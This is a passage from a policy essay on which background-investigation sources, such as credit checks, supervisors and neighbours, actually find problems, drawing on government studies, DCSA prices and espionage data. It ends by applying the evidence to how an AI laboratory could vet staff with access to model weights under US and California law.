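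The last column shows the lasting effect of the phasing research. Agencies could skip references and neighbours from 2005, and reinvestigations now include them only if something raises a concern.

The thresholds for those flags are secret too. Henderson writes for ClearanceJobs that, judging by the reports he has read, it takes a smaller bad debt to expand a Tier 5 investigation than a Tier 3 one. He thinks this is a mistake, because a debt that casts doubt on one person's judgment should do the same for another. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the cuts, because dropping a neighbour interview is fairly safe if any small sign of trouble brings it back, but much less safe if only a serious one does.

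### Shortcuts to clear the backlog

Investigators were meanwhile falling far behind. In 2015 hackers stole personal data from millions of background investigation records. The breach greatly reduced OPM's capacity to investigate, and by 2018 the agency had about 725,000 open cases, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group in charge of vetting reform.

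*FY2018 Q1 Security Clearance Reform* reports that officials approved seventeen measures in December 2017, including more reference interviews by telephone and video. In June 2018 they adjusted parts of the 2012 standards and let agencies put off many reinvestigations.

Under the deferrals described in DCSA's *Deferment FAQ*, the clearance holder still filled in the questionnaire. Officials then screened the answers and either ordered a reinvestigation or enrolled the person in automated record checks. For contractors, security officers were to submit the questionnaire six years after the last Top Secret investigation or ten years after the last Secret one, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *ODNI Implements Interim Measures to Reduce Investigation Backlog*.

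It is less clear what the June 2018 memorandum shortened, because the government restricted its circulation and described the changes only in general terms. A follow-up, ODNI's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), has been released with many redactions. It allowed investigators to question references by telephone, video or electronic interview, and to close cases without checking whether a man had registered for the draft. It also allowed agencies to stop reinvestigating people enrolled in an approved continuous vetting system. ClearanceJobsBlog's *Personnel Vetting Reform is Rolling Along* notes that the same document changed the thresholds for flagging debts and traffic violations.

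Older guidance had strongly discouraged remote interviews, but by 2022 they were an ordinary option. CACI's catalogue lets the investigator choose between telephone and video when a case has no serious issues. The investigator must meet the source in person if there is a serious issue or the source asks to meet.

HSToday, a homeland security news site, quoted an official report that the backlog of open cases fell from 725,000 to 657,000 after the June 2018 memorandum. It was below 214,000 by late January 2020. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the time for a Top Secret clearance fell from 411 days to 141 by early 2021.

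These figures measure speed, not what investigators missed. They also don't show that each investigation became much quicker, since investigators didn't have to carry out the deferred reinvestigations. The phasing trial included reopening a sample of shortened cases, but the published accounts of the backlog measures describe no similar test.

### The 2022 standards

Trusted Workforce 2.0 is the wider reform that began in 2018. Its Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards, which officials approved on 17 May 2022, replace the five tiers with three. According to the Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards*, the new High Tier combines Tier 5 with Tier 4, which covers high-risk public trust jobs. The Moderate Tier combines Tiers 2 and 3.

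A source-by-source list for the High Tier doesn't appear to be public. The government's *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* lists the standards and their appendices as "To be posted soon". Tier 4 includes interviews with a neighbour and people from work, but not with a social reference or, routinely, a former spouse. After the merger, the High Tier could extend those last two interviews to everyone or drop them for Top Secret applicants.

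Later documents do reveal the order of the work. ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* sets out three steps:

- The investigating agency first completes the "high-yield" record checks for the tier. The hiring agency may then let the applicant start work, and may grant temporary access to classified information.
- The investigating agency finishes the rest of the investigation, and only then does an adjudicator make the final decision.
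- If the decision is favourable, the agency enrols the person in continuous vetting.

This approach uses differences in yield to decide which sources to check first, not which to drop. If the remaining interviews reveal a problem, the government can still refuse the applicant, but she may already have been working for weeks or months.

Few applicants have gone through the High Tier so far. DCSA, which took over most investigations from OPM, first planned to sell it in fiscal 2024 (*FIN 22 01 FY23 FY24 Billing Rates*, 2022), but in late 2023 the Defense Department admitted that it could not deliver the necessary computer system as planned. DCSA's price notice for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, still lists the five older tiers and limits the three new ones to a small group of "early adopters" (DCSA, 2025). On that schedule, an ordinary Top Secret applicant in late 2026 still goes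 through Tier 5.

The change has been bigger for people who already hold clearances. The entire national security workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, and these automated checks have replaced periodic reinvestigation for nearly everyone. Clearance holders still submit a new questionnaire every five years, as ClearanceJobs notes, but investigators no longer interview their colleagues and former spouses on a fixed schedule. This is a much larger cut than PERSEREC tested, because its phased reinvestigation kept both of those interviews and one with the clearance holder.

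Recent news is mostly about processing and oversight. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that DCSA was trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a person. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) covered GAO's July call for stronger oversight of clearances. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that, after complaints from contractors, DCSA was gathering more information on how it handles alerts.

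### What an investigation costs

These are DCSA's standard prices for fiscal 2027 for agencies outside the Defense Department.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Tier 3, mostly records | $455 |
| Tier 5, full field investigation | $5,890 |
| Tier 5 reinvestigation | $3,230 |
| High Tier, early adopters only | $6,000 |
| Continuous vetting, per person per year | $83.40 |
| In-depth interview with the applicant | $1,139 |
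| Interview with someone who knows the applicant | $424 |
| Record search by an investigator | $275 |
| Search of public online information | $280 |
| Credit check | $12 |

A full field investigation costs about 13 times as much as one based on records. The Defense Department's prices differ because they include adjudication. It pays $6,240 for a full field investigation and $735 for one based on records. If a Tier 3 case raises an issue that requires an interview with the applicant, the interview adds $1,056.

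A High Tier investigation costs $6,000, slightly more than Tier 5 and far more than Tier 4 ($4,460). The price includes some foreign checks that DCSA otherwise charges for separately, so the rest of the investigation may be a little smaller than Tier 5. But DCSA would probably charge much less if it expected to drop most of the interviews under the unpublished High Tier standards.

An ordinary Tier 5 investigation doesn't include the online search, which agencies can buy as an extra. A credit check is available as an extra only with the most basic products, presumably because the others already include it.

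The separate prices also show roughly how much further cuts would save. Interviewing the one neighbour and one reference still required in Tier 5 would cost $848 if an agency ordered the interviews individually, or about 14 percent of the price of the whole investigation. The engineer's own interview and the seven interviews about her would cost $4,107, or 70 percent. These shares are approximate because individual orders may include more overhead per item than a package does.

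At these prices and with Carney's 1996 yields, each report of something the applicant had not disclosed would cost about $170 from credit checks, $3,500 from former spouses, $7,600 from employers and colleagues, and $18,000 from neighbours. These estimates are as rough as those for fiscal 1993, but the gap between credit checks and neighbours has widened since then because interview prices have risen much faster than credit check prices.

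## Do the sources that find the most problems also predict later misconduct?

A high-yield source often turns up information that adjudicators care about, but that doesn't show that the people concerned would have leaked secrets or failed at the job. If the guidelines list the wrong traits, a source can be very good at finding them without preventing any harm. This happened in 1978-79, when evidence of an applicant's homosexuality counted as a productive finding.

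Refusals can't show whether a source predicts misconduct either. If an agency turns the engineer down over her car loan, nobody learns how she would have behaved with a clearance. Researchers have to follow people who were granted clearances and compare what investigators knew at the start with what those people did later.

### Navy recruits, from investigation to discharge

Koucheravy used the 564 Navy files to make this comparison. The recruits enlisted between 1979 and 1982, and each investigation began within three months of enlistment. The table compares the 205 who finished their first term normally with the 289 whom the Navy discharged for misconduct, drug or alcohol abuse, a court martial, or a character or behaviour disorder. It leaves out the 70 recruits discharged for homosexuality.

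| In the investigation file | Finished normally | Adverse discharge | Estimated chance of adverse discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No derogatory information | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Any derogatory information | 60% | 80% | 5% |
| No ordinary high school diploma | 15% | 25% | 6% |
| At least one person refused to recommend the recruit | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| A major crime | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Drug use | 13% | 35% | 11% |
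| Recommendation score of zero or less | 2% | 30% | 37% |

The sample included a disproportionate number of failures by design, and the last column corrects for this. Of all investigated recruits, about 90.4 percent finished normally and 3.8 percent received one of these four discharges, so the average risk of such a discharge was about 4 percent.

The second row gives the share of successful recruits with derogatory information as 60 percent, while the thesis gives it as roughly 40 percent. The underlying counts show that 123 of 205 successful recruits had such information and 82 did not, so 40 percent is the share who had none. The corrected figure makes derogatory information look much less useful. Its correlation with an adverse discharge is only about 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. About 19 out of 20 recruits with derogatory information would have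 served normally.

Specific facts predicted later misconduct better. Drug use had a correlation of about 0.14 with misconduct, and much of that information came from the recruits themselves. In 72 cases, the first item recorded from the recruit's interview was marijuana use, one to five times. Recruits with a major crime in their background had roughly twice the average risk, and those without a diploma had about one and a half times the average. Koucheravy did not test job history separately, although for 77 recruits the first finding from employers was a dismissal. Credit checks turned up something on only 26 of the 564 recruits, too few to show much about whether debt predicts misconduct.

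These results fit those of *Screening Enlisted Accessions for Sensitive Military Jobs* (Crawford and Wiskoff, 1988), a review of how the services chose recruits for sensitive work. According to *Preliminary Analysis of the U.S. Army Security Screening Questionnaire* (Zimmerman, Fitz and colleagues, 1990), the review found that discharges for unsuitability were not much rarer in high-security jobs than in others, even though recruits for those jobs were screened intensively before the investigation began. The Navy figures may help explain this, because rejecting every recruit with a major crime on file would have lowered the Navy's adverse discharge rate only from about 4.1 to 3.4 percent. People in high-security jobs may also be supervised more closely, which would expose more of their misconduct.

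An adverse discharge is also very different from a security breach. Most of the recruits were young and in their first enlistment, and none of the outcomes was a leak. Whether a recruit received an adverse discharge also depended on the Navy's rules. Of the recruits discharged for homosexuality, 34 percent had at least eight favourable recommendations, compared with 18 percent of those who finished normally. The Navy recorded these recruits as failures even though the people who knew them evidently trusted them.

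### Did recommendations predict best?

The bottom row of the table has the most surprising result. Investigators asked people whether they would recommend the recruit for a position of trust. Koucheravy gave one point for each yes, took one away for each person who declined to comment or would recommend the recruit only under supervision, and took away three for each no. Of the 205 recruits who finished normally, most scored around six and only five scored zero or less, compared with 29 of the 65 discharged for misconduct.

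At the Navy's actual discharge rates, rejecting people with low scores would have caught about 127 of the 383 adverse discharges among 10,000 investigated recruits, but it would also have rejected about 220 people who would have served normally. The estimate of 220 is based on those five recruits, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 70 to 500. Koucheravy's suggestion that the rule would have a negligible effect on the good recruits was too optimistic. Still, about one in three of the people rejected would have had an adverse discharge, which is far better than anything else in the table.

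The result may partly reflect unfinished investigations. In the misconduct group, 19 recruits had no favourable recommendation, but only 12 had anyone who refused to recommend them. Some low scores could therefore mean that investigators spoke to very few people, perhaps because the recruit was already in trouble. The data exclude cancelled investigations but could include ones cut short. The scoring weights were also chosen partly because they gave the strongest result in these same files, and nobody tried them on new ones.

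If the pattern is real, the yield studies undervalue interviews with people who know the applicant, because they don't count praise or the reluctance of several acquaintances to recommend her. This argument is stronger for interviewing employers and references than for interviewing neighbours. Neighbours rarely said anything negative, and produced derogatory information on 30 recruits, compared with 172 for employers.

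The thesis does not compare how well the same kind of finding predicts later misconduct when it comes from different sources. For example, a police record of drug use might be a better or worse predictor than a friend's account or the recruit's own admission. The files contained enough information for at least a rough test.

### Spies who had passed an investigation

Clearances are mainly meant to prevent espionage, and most known American spies had one. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used public sources to study 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held clearances, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Ninety-five of the clearances were at the Top Secret level. Another 12 people had lost their access but used documents they had kept or information they remembered.

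So the government had approved at least 150 of the 209, or 72 percent, for access at some point. A high share is expected, because people without access have few secrets to sell. To judge investigations by this figure, we would also need to know how many potential spies they had kept out, which a database of convicted spies doesn't record.

The share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18 percent among those who began before 1980 to 43 percent among those who began after 1989. The increase may partly reflect a wider definition of espionage, since the later cases include more export violations and other offences that do not require access to classified information.

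An earlier study, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), examined 150 cases and found that 80 percent of the spies had shown at least one concern listed in the adjudicative guidelines. By itself, this is weak evidence that such concerns predict espionage, because 60 percent of the Navy recruits who served normally also had something derogatory on file, although the two studies defined problems differently. The spies' problems may also have developed long after the first investigation, or come to light only because of the arrest.

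Herbig and Wiskoff warn that such concerns can't predict espionage, because they are common and spies are rare. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* cites a count of 3.2 million people with clearances in 1993. If a fifth of them had at least one concern, that would be 640,000 people. About two Americans a year are known to have started spying in the 1990s. If 80 percent of them came from the group with concerns, that would be 1.6 people a year, or one in 400,000 of that group. Even if there were ten times as many undiscovered spies, an agency that suspected everyone with a debt or a drinking problem would be wrong about nearly all of them.

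Foreign ties have the same limitation. Naturalised citizens made up 17 percent of the spies but less than 4 percent of the population, which suggests a higher risk. But there were only about 25 of them over half a century, so the risk for any one naturalised citizen is still tiny. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments and only 6 percent of the others, but this comparison concerns how people became spies, not how likely they were to become one.

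### Before or after hiring?

A background investigation can find a motive for spying only if the motive already exists. The Moynihan Commission concluded that few people take government or contractor jobs intending to spy. It relied partly on Project SLAMMER, which the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes as a research programme that assessed convicted American spies directly. The commission named two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already foreign agents when the government hired them. It thought poor initial screening was at least partly to blame for their hiring.

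In a third case, which came to light later, Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, a part-time State Department teacher, in about 1978 and told him to find work that would give him access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a clearance in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2009. Agents who take jobs in order to spy prepare for screening and may be unusually hard to catch, so they are probably more common among all spies than among convicted ones, though we can't know by how much.

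More often, the motive came later. Herbig describes Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer and contractor who was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese student at a conference. They began an affair and he gave her classified information. He had to report his foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the form to a man's. Investigators could not have predicted this by interviewing his college friends or early neighbours. About a quarter of the spies in the 2002 study had gone through a divorce, a death or another personal crisis in the months before they tried to spy.

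Repeat checks have a better chance of catching such changes, but their record is mixed. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who were screened while they were spying and kept their clearances. But Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets in 1994, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. That led to surveillance, a review of his travel and finances, and his arrest about a year later.

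These cases weaken the argument for spending heavily to investigate every applicant's distant past in detail. They are less relevant to sources such as former spouses and supervisors, who may notice a crisis when it happens. But these people can help only if someone asks them at the right time or they come forward themselves.

### Why loyalty rarely comes up in revocations

Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 percent of the spies who began after 1989, second only to money at 28 percent. But Fischer and Morgan found that allegiance was almost never a factor in the Defense Department's revocations in fiscal 1998, and that adjudicators rarely cited foreign preference or foreign influence.

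The simplest explanation is that disloyal people are rare. In the 1990s the government caught about three spies a year. Even if all three had worked for the Defense Department and lost their clearances through the ordinary process, they would have been three of the year's 2,033 revocations. But foreign ties are common among applicants, so rarity doesn't explain the lack of foreign influence cases.

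Questions about foreign ties may instead be settled before a clearance is granted. Applicants usually disclose relatives abroad, so an adjudicator can consider them then and has little reason to reopen the matter unless something changes. This probably explains much of the gap for foreign influence. It explains the gap for allegiance less well, because allegiance problems hardly appeared among the findings on applicants in 1978-79 either, though disloyal people may have decided not to apply.

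Investigations may also miss disloyalty. Myers admired Fidel Castro and had made illegal trips to Cuba, but he kept his clearance for more than 20 years. Disloyalty can also be recorded as a different problem. If Bishop's employer had discovered the false name on his form before it discovered the leak, an adjudicator could have revoked his clearance for dishonesty. Since undetected spies don't appear in any of the files, the low count in 1998 is not evidence that the sources are good at finding them.

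### Can a check work by finding nothing?

Defenders of checks that rarely find problems often argue that the checks act as a deterrent. Applicants may answer more honestly, and people with something serious to hide may never apply.

The DCI Security Committee found some suggestion in its survey that investigations discourage people from applying, but could not measure this. Officials told the Moynihan Commission that the polygraph discourages some people from seeking highly sensitive jobs. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of agencies that use the polygraph, and the commission does not cite a count of how many people were discouraged.

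Counting withdrawals doesn't solve the problem. At one agency, about 10 percent of applicants withdrew after applying for a clearance, often because they could no longer afford to wait. Other applicants withdraw because they wrongly assume that something in their past rules them out. A frightening investigation may therefore drive away good applicants along with bad ones.

Deterrence is also a much better argument for investigating people than for keeping any particular interview. A check can deter only those who know about it, and the Moynihan Commission found that many applicants had little idea what an investigation involved. Someone with only a vague fear of being found out would probably be just as afraid if investigators stopped visiting neighbours. The argument is more convincing for a check, such as verifying a degree, that applicants know about and that could expose a specific lie.

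An agency could test whether neighbour interviews make applicants more honest by randomly assigning applicants to investigations with or without them, and truthfully telling each group what to expect before they fill in the questionnaire. Both groups would still undergo police and credit checks. If the interviews encourage honesty, applicants who don't expect them should admit a smaller share of the problems that those checks reveal. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in admissions from 73 percent, roughly the rate in 1978-79, to 68 percent, the agency would need about 1,300 problems in each group. If one in five applicants had a problem, that would require roughly 6,500 applicants per group.

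The effect on who applies is harder to measure because the agency would have to vary the message before it had any applicants. It could describe the interviews prominently in job advertisements in some regions but not others, then compare how many people applied and how many of them had police records or serious debts. A fall in applications from people with clean records would be a drawback.

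## What could an AI laboratory leave out of its vetting?

An AI laboratory's most valuable secrets include its model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company that built it, so a laboratory has to decide whom to trust with them. It can't adopt the government's background investigation unchanged, because it has fewer legal powers and hires different people.

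### What laboratories and their advisers propose

Most large developers have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights as common to twelve of them. *Foundational Security Practices*, from the laboratories' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also advises firms to run insider threat detection programmes. Two outside groups have gone further and proposed how deeply to vet people in different jobs.

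A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights. The lowest should stop amateur hackers, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same levels to the techniques that make models better. Background screening begins at level 3, for roles such as security staff and researchers who work closely with these techniques. At level 4, staff also have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice any misuse. Level 5 limits access to people with a clearance from a single country or something equivalent.

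The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were especially worried about human sources, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation or at conferences. A background investigation can't do much about such leaks, because a researcher who talks too freely may have a clean record.

The other group is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with laboratory security staff and takes its name from level 5. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access. The lowest tier gets baseline checks, and the top two get interviews with the person and with references. The task force's companion page, *Personnel Screening*, proposes rescreening staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. By comparison, clearance holders fill in a new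 questionnaire every five years, with automated checks in between.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the tiers as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but do not settle whether any private version is strong enough. The SL5 Task Force is therefore developing a second option, in which the government would investigate laboratory staff itself. This option might require a new law.

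The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from early June to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't commit any agency to provide that help.

On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to police themselves, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the terms binding. As long as they stay voluntary, each company can decide how deeply to vet its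 staff.

### What a private employer can't do

Suppose the engineer gives up on the defence job and applies to an AI laboratory in California, where most leading laboratories are headquartered. She will work directly with model weights, and the laboratory wants to know as much about her as the government would.

An AI laboratory can't apply for a security clearance on a candidate's behalf just because the job is sensitive. According to RAND's guide for applicants, a federal agency has to sponsor the candidate, and the candidate's official duties have to require access to classified information. A company's own model weights are valuable but not normally classified.

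The laboratory also has less access to records than clearance investigators do. Federal law requires criminal justice agencies to give those investigators criminal history records, but a private employer generally can't search the FBI's fingerprint file unless a specific law allows it, as some do for banks and nuclear plants. Most employers rely on court records and commercial databases, which show convictions but often lack the police officer's account of what happened.

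If the laboratory hires an outside firm to vet an applicant, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies. The laboratory must tell the applicant about the firm's report and get her written permission. If it plans to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy. The act covers credit reports and interviews in which the firm asks her neighbours, friends or associates about her character.

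California's own law on such reports also requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. His objection is fair for that kind of assessment, but disclosing credit and court records helps the employer too, since the applicant is the person most likely to notice that a debt belongs to somebody else. A laboratory can avoid many of these rules by having its own staff interview former supervisors.

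Other laws limit the questions themselves:

- California employers can use credit reports only for certain jobs. These include jobs with access to trade secrets and similar confidential information, so the engineer's job would very probably qualify, but a receptionist's might not.
- They must generally make a conditional offer before asking about convictions, and must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job.
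- They can't hold most arrests against an applicant if no conviction followed, and they generally can't ask about past cannabis use.
- Federal disability law forbids questions about an applicant's health before a conditional offer.

The government's questionnaire asks about arrests, drugs and mental health, so a laboratory that simply photocopied it would break the law.

A laboratory can't use the polygraph either, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring an applicant to take a lie detector test, or even suggesting it. An exception lets the federal government test employees of some national security contractors, but it doesn't let the contractors do the testing themselves. A laboratory therefore has no equivalent of the source with by far the highest productivity index in the 1978-79 survey, and has to rely more on its ordinary interview.

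Discrimination law matters most when a laboratory vets people for foreign ties. Employers can't treat applicants differently because of their national origin. They also can't turn away citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A laboratory that investigated only its Chinese-born researchers would take a large legal risk. The risk is lower if it asks everyone in the same role the same questions about foreign contacts and judges the answers by what each person has done.

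California also forbids discrimination by marital status. A rule that required an extra interview only for divorced applicants would risk a lawsuit, even though former spouses had the highest undisclosed yield in Carney's 1996 study.

Just Security suggests that government help could solve part of the problem. An agency could keep the sensitive information and only advise the laboratory whether to give someone access. That would protect intelligence sources, but the applicant might have no way to correct a mistake. Clearance applicants receive a statement of reasons and can usually appeal, and this arrangement ought to include something similar.

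### Different people, different problems

The people in the government studies were not much like AI researchers. In PERSEREC's trial of phased reinvestigations, 96 percent of the people whose cases the agency reopened were US citizens by birth. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign nationals is lower. It also covers only leading researchers, not everyone with access to the model weights.

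Excluding foreigners would be simple but very damaging. The US government came close to ordering it in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive. In response, Anthropic suspended access for all customers, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The level 5 rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would have a similar effect on the most sensitive research, because it rules out routine sharing with foreign staff.

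In Carney's sample, finances were the first issue listed in 28 percent of cases and foreign influence in 15 percent. At a laboratory, the order could well be reversed. Someone on a high salary is less likely to fall behind on a car loan. A researcher who moved to the United States two years ago has only two years of American credit and court records, so a clean report on her doesn't cover the decade before she moved.

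Credit checks can still be useful when pay is high. Many researchers come straight from graduate school, so a credit report at hiring covers the years before they earned much. Gambling can also ruin someone financially on any salary. But a laboratory should expect credit checks to turn up less than Carney found, and should not treat a good credit report as a sign of loyalty.

Age is another difference. Everyone in that sample was at least 28, and half of those with a recorded age were 38 or older. A 25-year-old researcher may never have had a full-time job. A laboratory should interview her thesis supervisor as it would an employer, since that academic is the closest equivalent she has to a former supervisor at work. If the academic works abroad, a video call is good enough for most purposes.

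None of the older studies tested a good way to check foreign ties. Applicants disclosed nearly all the foreign connections that investigators found in 1978-79, but the survey couldn't count the ones investigators missed.

Just Security recommends borrowing a test from US arms export rules: whether a person has "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. This test is better than nationality because it would flag an American with an undisclosed contract at a foreign defence university and clear most researchers who merely grew up abroad. But contact with nationals includes phoning one's parents, so the laboratory also needs to ask what each contact involves.

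Unlike most clearance applicants, AI researchers publish papers that list their co-authors, employers and often funders. A laboratory can compare these with the questionnaire in about an hour. None of the yield studies measured this source. It could catch an omitted affiliation, but it wouldn't reveal a secret relationship with an intelligence service.

### Sorting the sources

Just Security would limit vetting for most laboratory employees to a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. It would review foreign contacts for people who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons-related topics. It would reserve the most rigorous scrutiny for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The table below applies to those few and to people in comparably sensitive roles.

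| Source | When to use it | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured questionnaire and interview | Always | Applicants supplied the issue in 81% of the 1996 cases | Strong |
| Recent supervisors and colleagues | Always | More undisclosed reports than any other type of interview in 1996 | Fairly strong |
| Credit report | Always, where the law allows | More undisclosed reports than any other source, at very low cost | Moderate |
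| Criminal court records | Always, after an offer | Local police files did well, but employers see less of them | Moderate |
| Identity, degree and past jobs | Always, but only once | Few or no hidden problems in old files, but recent hiring fraud | Moderate |
| Developed references | After a warning sign | Rarely added anything when other sources were clean | Fairly strong |
| Former spouses | After a warning sign, with legal advice | Highest undisclosed yield, but legally risky | Moderate |
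| Public online posts | After a warning sign | Pilots found something worth following up in 10 to 20% of searches | Weak |
| Neighbours | Never as routine | Lowest undisclosed yield of any interview | Strong |
| Residence records | Never as routine | Nothing undisclosed in 556 checks | Strong |
| Listed references | Never as routine | Almost never the only source of a finding | Fairly strong |

The ratings in the last column apply to where each source is placed, not to the source itself. For example, there is strong support for leaving neighbours out. Ordinary employers already screen people without them. Truyo's *Screen Individuals* reproduces guidance for US defence contractors, which gives criminal and credit checks as its example of how to screen people who handle sensitive but unclassified information. The British government's baseline check covers identity, employment history, the right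 to work and criminal records, according to Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*.

The questionnaire and interview deserve most of a laboratory's vetting effort. In the 1978-79 survey, agencies had never asked applicants about two-thirds of the financial problems they later found, so a laboratory should write out its questions and ask every candidate for the same role all of them. This also makes it easier to show that it treats people equally. Applicants often understate how serious their problems are, so the laboratory should follow up on anything they admit.

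Interviews with listed references are the hardest to justify leaving out, because Thiergart and colleagues recommend reference interviews for the top two tiers. But a reference doesn't have to be a friend the applicant picked. If the laboratory has time for three interviews, the evidence favours interviewing two recent supervisors and a close colleague over three people from the applicant's list. Former colleagues have usually seen how the applicant handles rules and confidential information, while friends may not have.

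The best argument for keeping more interviews is Koucheravy's Navy data, in which reluctance to recommend a recruit predicted later misconduct better than any single fact. That result may partly reflect unfinished investigations, and the recommendations came from employers as well as friends. A laboratory can get much of the benefit by asking every supervisor whether they would trust the applicant with something valuable, and treating an evasive answer as a warning sign.

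A laboratory can reserve some sources for cases with a warning sign only if its routine checks are good enough to reveal one. In PERSEREC's trial, investigators could look at local police files, interview former spouses and question the clearance holder at length before deciding whether to go further. A laboratory has less information, so it should investigate further after even a minor warning sign, such as one unexplained gap in employment or one contradiction between the questionnaire and a supervisor's account. If it waits for something serious, it will miss more disqualifying information than the trial did.

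The harm from a missed problem also depends on what one employee can do alone. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on the most capable models, and would physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With those controls, a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice or a long time to steal the weights. Research ideas are harder to protect this way because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, they are often short enough for one person to remember. A laboratory might therefore need to vet a senior researcher who knows its best methods as carefully as an engineer with access to the weights.

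### An example with 1,000 hires

Suppose a laboratory hires 1,000 people for sensitive roles and 24 percent of them have an issue, the same as the share of cases with adverse information in the 1978-79 survey. The next table applies the undisclosed yields from Carney's study to those 240 people. It also shows the result if only 15 percent have an issue, and the cost of running one check of each type on all 1,000 hires at DCSA's fiscal 2027 prices.

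| Source | Undisclosed reports if 24% have an issue | If 15% have an issue | Cost for 1,000 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report | 17 | 11 | $12,000 |
| Interviews with employers and colleagues | 13 | 8 | $424,000 |
| Developed references | 10 | 6 | $424,000 |
| Employment records | 9 | 6 | $275,000 |
| Local police and court records | 8 | 5 | $275,000 |
| Listed references | 8 | 5 | $424,000 |
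| Neighbours | 6 | 4 | $424,000 |
| Residence records | 0 | 0 | $275,000 |

At the higher rate, each undisclosed report costs about $700 from a credit check, $32,000 from an employer or colleague, and $76,000 from a neighbour. A laboratory might pay much less by telephoning people itself, but that would make every interview cheaper, so reports from neighbours would still cost the most.

The reports in each column can't be added together, because several sources may describe the same person. The rows for the higher rate total 71, but in the 1996 sample the applicant had not supplied the issue in 187 of 1,028 cases, which would be about 44 of the 240 people here.

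Few of the 44 would be unsuitable by the government's standards. Among the 1996 cases that reviewers re-examined, agencies refused 19 percent of those that involved no polygraph. At that rate, eight of the 44 would lose the job. If neighbours' reports were as serious as the rest, about one of the six would concern someone an agency would refuse, and the problem might well have come up in another source anyway.

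The starting figure of 24 percent is very uncertain because it counts traffic fines and allegations that proved false, and it comes from investigations carried out almost half a century ago. PERSEREC offers the nearest modern comparison. In an earlier review, 23 percent of the Defense Department's Top Secret reinvestigations contained issue-relevant information in at least one of the main sources. In the trial, investigators found such information in 15 percent of cases. But those people had all passed a previous investigation.

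The yields may not be the same at an AI laboratory either. Credit checks on a well-paid workforce would probably produce fewer than 17 undisclosed reports, and a good questionnaire would reduce the number further by getting people to mention their debts. The 1996 figures also don't show how often each source revealed an undisclosed foreign tie, which is the problem laboratories worry about most.

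Suppose the routine checks in this example raise a concern about 240 of the hires and nothing about the other 760. Interviewing a neighbour, a listed reference and a developed reference for each of the 760 would cost about $967,000. In the trial, these interviews added something in four of 391 cases where routine checks had raised no concern. At that rate, they would turn up something new about eight of the 760 people, or between about two and 20 given the trial's margin of error. PERSEREC judged the information in its four cases to be relatively minor, so the laboratory would pay roughly $125,000 for each minor discovery.

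First-time applicants have more problems than clearance holders, and a laboratory's routine checks are weaker than the government's, so the true number could be higher. But even if there were 20 discoveries, each would cost almost $50,000. Most laboratories could find a better use for the money, such as longer interviews with applicants or better monitoring after they start work.

### Do fake job applicants change the answer?

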